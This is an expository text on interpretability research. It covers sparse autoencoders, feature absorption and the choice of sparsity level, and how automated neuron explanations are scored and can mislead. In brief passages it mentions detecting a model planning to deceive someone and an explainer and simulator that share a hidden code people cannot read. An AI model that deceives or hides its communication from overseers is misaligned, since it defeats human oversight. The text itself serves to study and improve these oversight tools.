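A framework can reconstruct perfectly by having one concept per input. For a million tokens, it would have a million concepts with names like "token 583,201", and each concept's direction would be its token's activations. Each token activates only its own concept, so the reconstruction error is zero. But this framework is a lookup table that doesn't show what any two tokens have in common, and it has no concept for a new token.

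### Why researchers add sparsity, and why it is not enough

Different combinations of concept values can rebuild the same activations, and the sparsity penalty helps select between them during training. Bricken and colleagues explain that finding the right combination is possible only because most of the values should be zero. The penalty also discourages rotations, which usually make nearly every concept active on every token.

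Researchers measure sparsity in two main ways. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. L1 is the sum of the latents' strengths. An autoencoder could lower its L1 without becoming sparser by doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by giving every direction a length of 1.

Requiring sparsity does not rule out a lookup table with one concept per input, which has an L0 of 1 and zero error. No useful concept set can beat it on both measures. An autoencoder with far fewer latents than inputs cannot memorise its whole training set, but the objective still rewards narrow concepts. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that optimising only for reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide and sparse autoencoders. When they also took description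 length into account, the best concepts for images of handwritten digits were line segments rather than memorised digits or tiny fragments.

The concepts also depend on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. There are several common rules:

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the rule that Bricken and colleagues used.
- **TopK** keeps the k strongest latents on each input and sets the others to zero.
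- **BatchTopK** keeps the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, so the number can vary from one input to the next.
- **JumpReLU** sets each latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned in training.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared these rules on images of handwritten digits, using 1,000 concepts with about 10 active per image. The concepts from the ReLU autoencoder looked like whole digits, while those from the other three looked mostly like pen strokes. All four learned from the same images, so the images alone did not determine the concepts. Whole digits might be more useful for studying how a network recognises a 7, and strokes for studying how it tells a 7 from a 1.

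### Animals, dogs and feature absorption

Sparsity can also make a simple concept misleading. Suppose a model represents "animal" by a direction a and "dog" by a direction d, which are at right angles and have length 1. Every dog is an animal, so the activations are a + d for a dog and a for a cat. (For simplicity, cats have no direction of their own.)

One dictionary, or set of directions, is {a, d}. Another is {a, (a + d)/√2}, where dividing by √2 gives the combined direction a length of 1.

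| | {a, d} | {a, (a + d)/√2} |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on a cat | a at strength 1 | a at strength 1 |
| Active latents on a dog | a and d, each at strength 1 | (a + d)/√2 at strength 1.41 |
| Error on cats and dogs | 0 | 0 |
| L0 on a dog | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost on a dog | 2 | 1.41 |

Training therefore favours the dictionary with the combined direction, in which the "animal" latent is zero for dogs. An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern. It can compute the "animal" latent as the dot product of the activations with a − d, which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. It can compute the other latent as the dot product with √2 d, which gives 0 for a cat and 1.41 for a dog.

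Anyone who relied on the label "animal" would wrongly predict that the latent fires on dogs. The label would still seem right to a researcher who looked at the latent's strongest activations, which would be on cats, horses and elephants. The latent is specific but not sensitive, in the terms used earlier for the Arabic-script latent.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption, because the latent for the narrow concept absorbs the direction of the broad one. They prove that training rewards each step towards it. In their proof, a number δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On a dog, the "animal" latent has strength 1 − δ, and the "dog" latent has strength 1 and direction d + δa. The rebuilt activations are

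(1 − δ)a + (d + δa) = a + d

so the error is zero for every δ, while the L1 cost falls from 2 to 1. The cost falls further than in the table because the proof does not fix the length of the directions. With a fixed length of 1, the cost is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

Full absorption depends on the hierarchy. If the dog direction sometimes appeared without the animal direction, the second dictionary could rebuild d only if a had a negative strength, which latents cannot have. Chanin and colleagues tested this with artificial data containing four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned all four correctly. When one concept occurred only with another, its latent absorbed the other's direction. When the narrow concept occurred without the broad one 5 percent of the time, the absorption was partial. The broad concept's latent had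 a strength of 1.00 when its concept occurred alone and 0.67 when both occurred.

They found the same pattern in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent words starting with "s", but on "short", a latent that responds to variants of that word fired instead. The researchers compared both latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the first letter from the activations. The "short" latent pointed only slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity of 0.12), but it was about five times as strong on "short" as the "s" latent usually is, so the two contributed similar amounts in that direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters. Zeroing it had little effect when they first removed the part that pointed in the probe's direction.

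The absorption rate, which measures how often this happens, is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of tokens whose first letter the probe identifies correctly. A case counts as absorbed if none of the main latents for the letter fire, and one other latent points partly in the probe's direction and has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rates were higher in wider and sparser ones. They think the measure underestimates the problem because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly.

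*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B with an average of 40 active latents. A Matryoshka autoencoder with the same sparsity had a rate of 0.05. A Matryoshka autoencoder is trained so that its first few latents reconstruct the activations by themselves, as does a larger group that contains them, and so on. If "animal" is in the smallest group and "dog" is not, the "animal" latent has to fire on dogs for that group to reconstruct those activations well. This method has since become common, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, uses it.

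The Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly worse than the BatchTopK ones, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction alone would pick BatchTopK, which had ten times as much absorption. Absorption can also change greatly with almost no change in how well the model predicts when reconstructed activations replace the originals. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty meant to reduce absorption. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one setting of the penalty cut the absorption rate from 0.20 to 0.06, while a score for how well the replacement preserves the model's predictions went from 0.960 to 0.963.

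### Too few active latents

Absorption occurs even when reconstruction is perfect. When an autoencoder cannot activate enough latents to reconstruct perfectly, minimising the error can favour the wrong directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with two concepts whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The first occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs, both occur together on 40 percent, and neither occurs on the remaining 20 percent. The autoencoder has two latents but can activate only one at a time.

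If its latents match the two concepts, it reconstructs the first concept perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, it has to leave one out, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Now suppose that the first latent's direction is a mixture, with 0.6 parts of the first concept to 0.4 parts of the second. Its error is 0.308 when the first concept occurs alone and 0.077 when both occur. The average is

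0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154

The mixed latent gives less than half the error of the correct one. The absorbing dictionary from the dog example would have zero error, because the second concept never occurs alone here. It would use one latent for the first concept and another for the sum of the two.

A larger experiment used 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present on each input. An autoencoder trained with an L0 of 11 learned all the concepts correctly. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an MSE of 2.73, and every latent was a mixture of concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an autoencoder by hand from the 50 correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its MSE was 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting error against L0, and on such a plot the correct autoencoder would look worse than the trained one.

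Better training would not fix this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct directions are not a local minimum, so small changes to them reduce the error. In a test with five concepts, they started an autoencoder at the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8 instead of the correct 2, and training moved it away. Each latent mixed in positive amounts of concepts that often occurred with its own, and negative amounts of concepts that rarely did. For example, a latent for French poetry could acquire a negative component of Harry Potter.

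In a real language model, nobody knows how many concepts are present on a token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the number by training autoencoders with different L0 values and measuring how similar the directions within each autoencoder are to one another. Mixing the same concept into many latents makes the directions more similar, so the similarity should be lowest near the right L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate that the right L0 is 200 to 250, while most public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

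That estimate is uncertain. In some layers the similarity is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so it is better for ruling out very low values than for finding the best one. The estimate agrees with results on more than 100 classification tasks, where small groups of latents worked best at an L0 of around 200. But in Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments, single latents identified letters best at an L0 between 25 and 100. The best value varied from letter to letter, so there may be no single L0 that suits every concept.

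### How many true concepts does an autoencoder recover?

The experiment with 50 concepts suggests that an autoencoder with the right L0 will find the right concepts. Korznikov and colleagues made the task harder by packing 3,200 concepts into 100 dimensions, so that their directions overlapped. Each input contained 20 concepts on average. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings were correct.

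When all the concepts were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. The researchers suggest that its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input allows fewer alternative solutions.

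In a more realistic version, the most common concepts appeared in about 1 in 16 inputs and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four autoencoders explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the concepts (almost 1,400), while the others recovered 7 to 9 percent (about 250 each).

Nearly all the recovered concepts were common, which helps explain the high scores. With these frequencies, the most common 8 percent of concepts account for about 55 percent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for about 99 percent. TopK's result is therefore better than it sounds for describing typical text, but much worse for finding a rare concept, such as one active only when a model is planning to deceive someone.

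The artificial concepts occur independently, but real concepts are often related. Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder, which seems likely given the results on absorption.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

With a real model, researchers cannot count the true concepts an autoencoder has found. They can, however, check whether it does better than one that has been prevented from learning. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

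- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change. The autoencoder learns only when to activate them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent are random and never change. The autoencoder learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

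With an L0 of 160, the fully trained JumpReLU autoencoder explained 85 percent of the variance. The soft-frozen version explained 79 percent, the frozen encoder 60 percent and the frozen decoder 58 percent.

The soft-frozen version also did well on other tests. In one, a language model wrote a description of each latent from texts that activated it, and a second model used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 88 percent of the time for a soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder and 90 percent for a fully trained one, with 50 percent expected by chance. Another test measured whether changing the latents could alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. The soft-frozen version matched or beat the fully trained one on this test.

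Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores cannot show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful concepts. Their conclusion is convincing for the description and editing scores, but less so for reconstruction. The soft-frozen directions are not really random. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept it began at right angles to. The versions that kept one part entirely random left 40 to 42 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 15 percent for the fully trained autoencoder.

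Even so, 58 percent is a high score for a set of random directions. An autoencoder with tens of thousands of directions can find 160 that roughly add up to almost any list of activations. An explained variance of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that the directions mean anything. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a reason to abandon them.

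### Can one dictionary contain all of a model's concepts?

All of these experiments assume that there is one correct dictionary. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that there may not be. He accepts for the sake of argument that each concept is a single number that the model can read off the activations along a fixed direction. But he denies that the activations must therefore be the sum of all the concepts, each multiplied by its direction.

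His example is a model that represents a thousand animals by fifty attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length. The animals' directions all lie in the fifty-dimensional space of the attributes, so "elephant" is a particular combination of attributes. Some parts of the model use the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attribute directions, for example to work out that a furry animal could be a problem for someone with allergies. The model may also use the "size" direction for houses and economies.

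A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let "size" be (1, 0), "furriness" be (0, 1) and "bear" be (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions a bear, the activations are (0.8, 0.6), and three dictionaries rebuild them exactly:

| Dictionary | Concept values for a bear | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | bear 1 | 1 |
| Attributes | size 0.8, furriness 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Both | bear 0.5, size 0.4, furriness 0.3 | 1.2 |

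The dictionary with both kinds of concept has the right directions but the wrong values. It gives size a value of 0.4, while the parts of the model that use size read 0.8 from the activations. If all three concepts had their correct values, they would sum to (1.6, 1.2), which is twice the true activations.

Choosing only one kind of concept makes part of the model hard to understand. In the full example, a dictionary of animals turns a simple calculation about size into a thousand small contributions from different animals, while a dictionary of attributes turns a simple fact about elephants into a combination of fifty attributes. The sparsity penalty favours the animal dictionary, even though that dictionary makes the parts of the model that use size harder to understand.

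Critics reply that in this example the attributes are the model's real concepts, and "elephant" is only a name for a common combination of them. The model could not represent an elephant separately from its attributes, so it could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. One critic adds that if further training gave animals a new attribute, such as their Scrabble score, new calculations about elephants would include it and old ones would not, so the two would no longer share one concept of an elephant.

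Bushnaq agrees that the animals in his example cannot have arbitrary attributes, but he does not think this makes the attributes a sufficient description. Neurons are also basic units from which everything else can be built, yet researchers still look for other concepts because calculations are hard to follow in terms of neurons. He says the model can represent a tiny elephant by adding "tiny" to "elephant", with some interference between the two. In response to the point about further training, he replies that directions can shift in any model. He also suggests that much the same problem would remain if each animal had an additional random component that acted as a label independent of its attributes, although he has not checked this carefully.

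The disagreement partly depends on what counts as a concept. The critics are right about the example if a concept has to be able to vary independently of the others, while Bushnaq is right if it can be any quantity that some part of the model uses. The second definition seems more useful for explaining how a model computes its output. Bushnaq guesses that real models often work this way, but his example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

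### What reconstruction error can still reveal

A high reconstruction error is still a sign that an interpretation is missing something. Bricken and colleagues say the error should be low because they aim to explain what the whole MLP layer does. A framework whose only concept is "Arabic script" might be very easy to understand, but we would learn almost nothing from it about text in other scripts. If the rebuilt activations exactly match the originals, putting them into the model cannot change its predictions.

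The error an autoencoder leaves when it rebuilds activations is partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear formula to predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of its length from the original activations. They also found that larger autoencoders mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones. An average error can therefore hide repeated failures on particular kinds of text, and making the autoencoder larger may not fix them. A researcher who studies only the latents would miss what the autoencoder leaves out in those contexts.

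A high error can come from the rule for finding concept values as well as from the concept set itself. Costa and colleagues explain that an ordinary encoder, which computes all the values in one step, works reliably only when the concepts' directions are nearly at right angles, but related concepts often have similar directions. Their alternative picks the concept that best matches the activations, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. On the digit images, it reconstructed better than the ordinary autoencoders at every level of sparsity they tried. Its error also kept falling as they added concepts, while the errors of the others levelled off. Before adding concepts to reduce an error, it therefore makes sense to check whether a better encoder could reduce it with the existing ones.

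## How can one test whether anyone understands the neuron?

A framework can reconstruct a neuron's activations using concepts that nobody understands. Researchers therefore test understanding by checking whether someone who has read a description of a neuron can predict when it will fire on new text and how it will affect the model's output. The reader is usually another language model, because people cannot work through hundreds of thousands of neurons. Most scores measure only how well the reader predicts when the neuron will fire.

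### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure that most later work builds on. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 of them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the details of the three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts of 64 tokens on which the neuron was most active, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
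2. A simulator, also GPT-4, reads only the explanation and some new text. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. The researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is the explanation's score.

If a is the true activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

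Suppose the explanation is "days of the week" and the text has five tokens:

| | the | film | opens | on | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The numerator is 30 and the denominator is √(12 × 80), or about 31, so the score is 0.97. If the simulator had put its 10 on "film" instead, the score would be −0.32. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a simulator can score 1 even if its predicted activations are all too large or too small by the same factor.

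Most neurons fire rarely, which leaves little to predict in random text. Bills and colleagues therefore also computed a "top-and-random" score on a mixture of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147 on this measure. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance. Over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledges that the vast majority of explanations score poorly.

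One possible reason is that many neurons are polysemantic and have no short explanation. To test the method on easier targets, Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain. They started from a random direction and had GPT-4 explain and simulate it. They then held the simulated activations fixed, adjusted the direction to correlate better with them, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5 percent of the neurons scored.

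So the layer contains directions that a short description fits well. But the researchers used the score to find them, and a few explainable directions could account for little of what the layer does.

A top-and-random score also mixes the skill of recognising which texts activate the neuron with that of recognising which tokens within a text do. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separated the two on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average. A predictor that gave every token its text's true average activation would score 0.288 without distinguishing between tokens in the same text.

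### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) proposed tests that need less compute for the latents of sparse autoencoders. A latent is inactive on nearly all tokens, so they argue that a good description should mainly help a reader tell active cases from inactive ones. In their detection test, a language model uses the description to predict which of several texts activate the latent. In their fuzzing test, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

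They estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each, using Llama 70B as the reader:

| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| Detection | $588 |
| Fuzzing | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 |

The all-at-once version of simulation needs the reader's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which companies with closed models generally don't provide.

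A description can pass fuzzing and fail detection, or the reverse. The latent described earlier that fires on "the" in materials science papers might get the description "the word 'the'". This would do well on fuzzing, because the marks in the active texts are on "the", but badly on detection, because most other texts contain the word too. A description that named only the topic would do well on detection but badly on fuzzing, because it wouldn't identify which word should be marked. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

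They also used the tests to compare ways of writing descriptions. An explainer given only the strongest activations wrote concise descriptions that rarely matched inactive texts but missed many weaker activations. Given examples from the whole range, it wrote broader descriptions, which were sometimes too broad to be informative. A test that used only strong activations would not have shown this difference.

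### Checking the best explanations of GPT-2 XL

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether high-scoring explanations are reliable. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

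For each neuron, they collected two kinds of sentences. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, and the researchers put each into a sentence to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for sequences that did activate the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. They then computed two rates:

- Precision, the share of described cases on which the neuron fires, was 0.64.
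- Recall, the share of the neuron's firings that the explanation covers, was 0.50.

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. It was zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations contain real information. But they also contain obvious mistakes. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

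Precision is more reliable than recall here, because recall depends on how many sentences of each kind go into the test. Among these 300 neurons, the F1 score correlated at −0.1 with the original score. The original score could not pick out the best explanations within this group, but it may still be useful for neurons with a wider range of scores, since every neuron in the sample scored highly on it.

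Huang and colleagues use a simple example to show how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original scores used five texts with strong activations and five random ones. The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of this is

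1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

so the explanation gets a perfect score 99.5 percent of the time, although half of what it describes never activates the neuron.

### Predicting what a neuron does to the output

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record a neuron's activation, and then set the neuron to that value while the model processes the first prompt. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer "2001".

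They used tasks of this kind for four concepts that appear in 27 percent of the explanations: numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Because a single neuron might have little effect, they swapped the activations of groups of neurons and measured how often the output changed as predicted. They chose the groups by the scores of explanations that mentioned the concept, by how selectively the neurons fired on the concept in the test inputs, or at random.

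Groups of neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random groups on most tasks. They did better for numbers, but still much worse than groups chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that fired most selectively accounted for 80 percent of the effect. Changing a single neuron did not change the model's answer on any task tested.

The failure of single neurons is weak evidence against the explanations, because other neurons can make up for the one that researchers change, as the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B showed. But this does not explain why groups chosen by explanation did worse than groups of the same size chosen by activation. The activation method may have done better partly because it used the test inputs themselves. The comparison with random groups is fairer, and it suggests that someone editing the model could not rely on these explanations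 to find the right neurons.

Paulo and colleagues later found that descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's, whereas OpenAI had found GPT-4's explanations to be worse than people's. They also wrote separate descriptions of each latent's effect on the output. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description.

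To score a description of this kind, they have the model generate text with and without an intervention on the latent. A second model reads both texts, and the score is the average of

log P(description | text with intervention) − log P(description | text without)

If the intervention makes the description twice as probable, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat one word, which is easy to describe but reveals little about the latent's normal role. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. Latents that scored low on fuzzing tended to score slightly higher on this test, so some latents that seem uninterpretable may be interpretable through their effects.

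### Two sanity checks for the scores

Huang and colleagues' example of the two years is one case of a more general problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that 19 existing methods for evaluating explanations share a structure. Each uses a metric to compare two lists with one entry per input. One list contains the neuron's activations, and the other records how strongly the described concept is present, according to labels, human raters or a language model. Evaluations can therefore differ in the metric, the source of the concept values, the inputs, and whether an entry stands for a token or a whole text.

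This makes it possible to test the metrics separately. Suppose a neuron fires on all pets and nothing else. If a metric considers only the cases where the neuron fires, "animals" looks as good as "pets". If it considers only the cases that the description covers, "dogs" looks as good as "pets". Oikarinen and colleagues turn these two mistakes into sanity checks:

- In the missing labels test, they start with a correct concept and randomly remove half of its positive labels, which makes it too specific.
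- In the extra labels test, they add random positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too general.

A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passes if its score drops by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90 percent of neurons.

An example with a rare concept shows why many metrics fail. Suppose 500 of a million tokens are in Korean, and a neuron fires on exactly those 500. A correct description scores 1 on every metric below. In this example, the description that is too specific covers 250 of the 500 tokens, and the one that is too general covers all 500 plus 500 others.

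| Metric | Too specific | Too general |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.9998 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9997 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because nearly all the tokens are inactive and both descriptions classify almost all of them correctly. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active tokens and on inactive ones, reveals the missing labels, but 500 mistakes among 999,500 inactive tokens barely change it. Only F1 and correlation clearly reveal both errors.

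Of the 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, five passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Cosine similarity, however, is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. AUC, which PRISM uses, failed whichever of the two lists was treated as the prediction. PRISM's version, which compares generated texts with random ones, favours descriptions that are too specific. If a neuron fires on all cats, texts about black cats will activate it more than random texts do, so "black cats" can get a nearly perfect score.

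Correlation passes when the inputs are a fair sample, but not with top-and-random sampling. In the Korean example, a sample of 25 random tokens and 25 strongly activating ones has about a 1.2 percent chance of containing any of the 500 wrong tokens, so the too-general description would almost always score as well as the correct one. Detection and fuzzing have the same problem when researchers choose the inactive texts at random, because few of those texts will contain cases that a description wrongly includes.

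Researchers use top-and-random sampling because a fair sample would need about 50,000 tokens to include 25 on which this neuron fires. A more efficient solution is to look for mistakes deliberately, as Huang and colleagues did when they generated examples from the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text, then combining them into an F1 score.

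The researchers also tested the metrics on neurons whose roles they knew, such as those in the final layer of a classifier. They measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores about 0. Correlation scored 0.88 on a fair sample and 0.66 on a top-and-random sample. Passing the sanity checks is therefore a useful sign, although the researchers describe it as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric.

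### Descriptions of a model that has learned nothing

Even an accurate description may reveal little about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

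In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. But the scores were close to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random representation every time it occurred, so that no token had a stable identity.

Bricken and colleagues tried a similar control in their one-layer model, with a different result. In a version with random weights, many latents fired on a single token and were easy to interpret, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. The automated scores also separated the trained and random versions. Model size may explain part of the difference between the studies, since Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for small random models, and a narrower gap between trained and random models at larger sizes. The choice of activations may matter too. Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries information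 about the current token directly, while Bricken and colleagues used the activations of the MLP neurons.

The high scores for random models may be accurate. The latents in these models mostly fired on one or a few tokens, and a description such as "the word 'return'" can predict very well when such a latent fires. A model with random weights still turns different tokens into different activations, and an autoencoder can pick them out. In trained models, the latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, but the fuzzing scores did not show this.

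A high score therefore shows that a description predicts a unit, but not that the unit reflects anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing scores with those from a random model, though they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Korznikov and colleagues similarly recommend comparing autoencoders with partly random ones. Some other measures are more sensitive to training. In image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that scores based on matching latents to human-labelled concepts dropped sharply when untrained autoencoders replaced trained ones.

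### Scores that do not depend on the description

A language model could also get a high score without using the description. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises this concern about a related task, in which a simulator uses an explanation to predict another model's answers. Chen found that this can happen with neurons and latents, because the way researchers build the tests can give the answers away.

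Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their descriptions, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. Its software marks an average of 1.9 tokens in texts that activate a latent and 3.6 in texts that do not. A rule that uses only the number of marks and the number expected in inactive texts had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

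This does not prove that the language models counted marks. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that counting no longer helped, Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. A more direct check is to give the simulator a description from the wrong latent. On new texts without the giveaways, Llama 3.1 8B had an average correlation of 0.194 when given the right descriptions and 0.019 when given shuffled ones. Jev, a commercial model, scored 0.331 and 0.013. Both models were clearly using the descriptions, although their predictions were far from accurate.

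Scores can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the latent. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that the change made no difference, and values below 0.5 are poor. For the small model Pythia-160M, they found:

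| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random choice of active texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Some of the variation between collections may be real, since a latent can behave differently on computer code and on encyclopedia articles. But choosing new texts from the same collection should not change which latents seem well understood. With simulation and detection, the ten best latents in one random draw of texts overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance. Averages over many latents were much more stable, so these scores are better for describing a large group than for picking out individual latents. Even in these averages, the differences between types of autoencoder were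 small compared with the effects of the procedure.

### Vague descriptions, hidden codes and human judges

A description may allow a language model to make good predictions and still be unclear to a person. One explanation of a GPT-2 XL neuron was "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai", which does not make clear whether the neuron should fire on "Paris". Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 percent of the explanations. The score depends on the simulator's interpretation of the phrase, which may differ from the reader's.

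Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a more precise form, such as a programming language. This would remove most of the ambiguity, but only people who know the language could read them. Concepts such as sarcasm would also be difficult to express this way, because they are easier to name than to define.

The explainer and simulator could also share a code that people do not understand. If both are copies of GPT-4, an odd choice of words might lead the simulator to the right predictions while meaning something else, or nothing, to a person. Bills and colleagues checked for this by asking people to compare explanations, and they preferred those with higher scores, which is reassuring about ordinary explanations. The risk is greater when a method repeatedly rewrites a description to improve its score, as Liu and colleagues do in NeuronScope, because any wording that happens to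 help the simulator will be kept. A simple check would be to replace the simulator with a model from a different family, or with a person.

Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. People rated how well each description fitted at least five texts, on a scale from "not related" to a full description of the activations. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The result for fuzzing is surprising because van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing scores change a lot with the wording. The two teams studied different models and calculated the score differently, so fuzzing may be reliable only in some setups.

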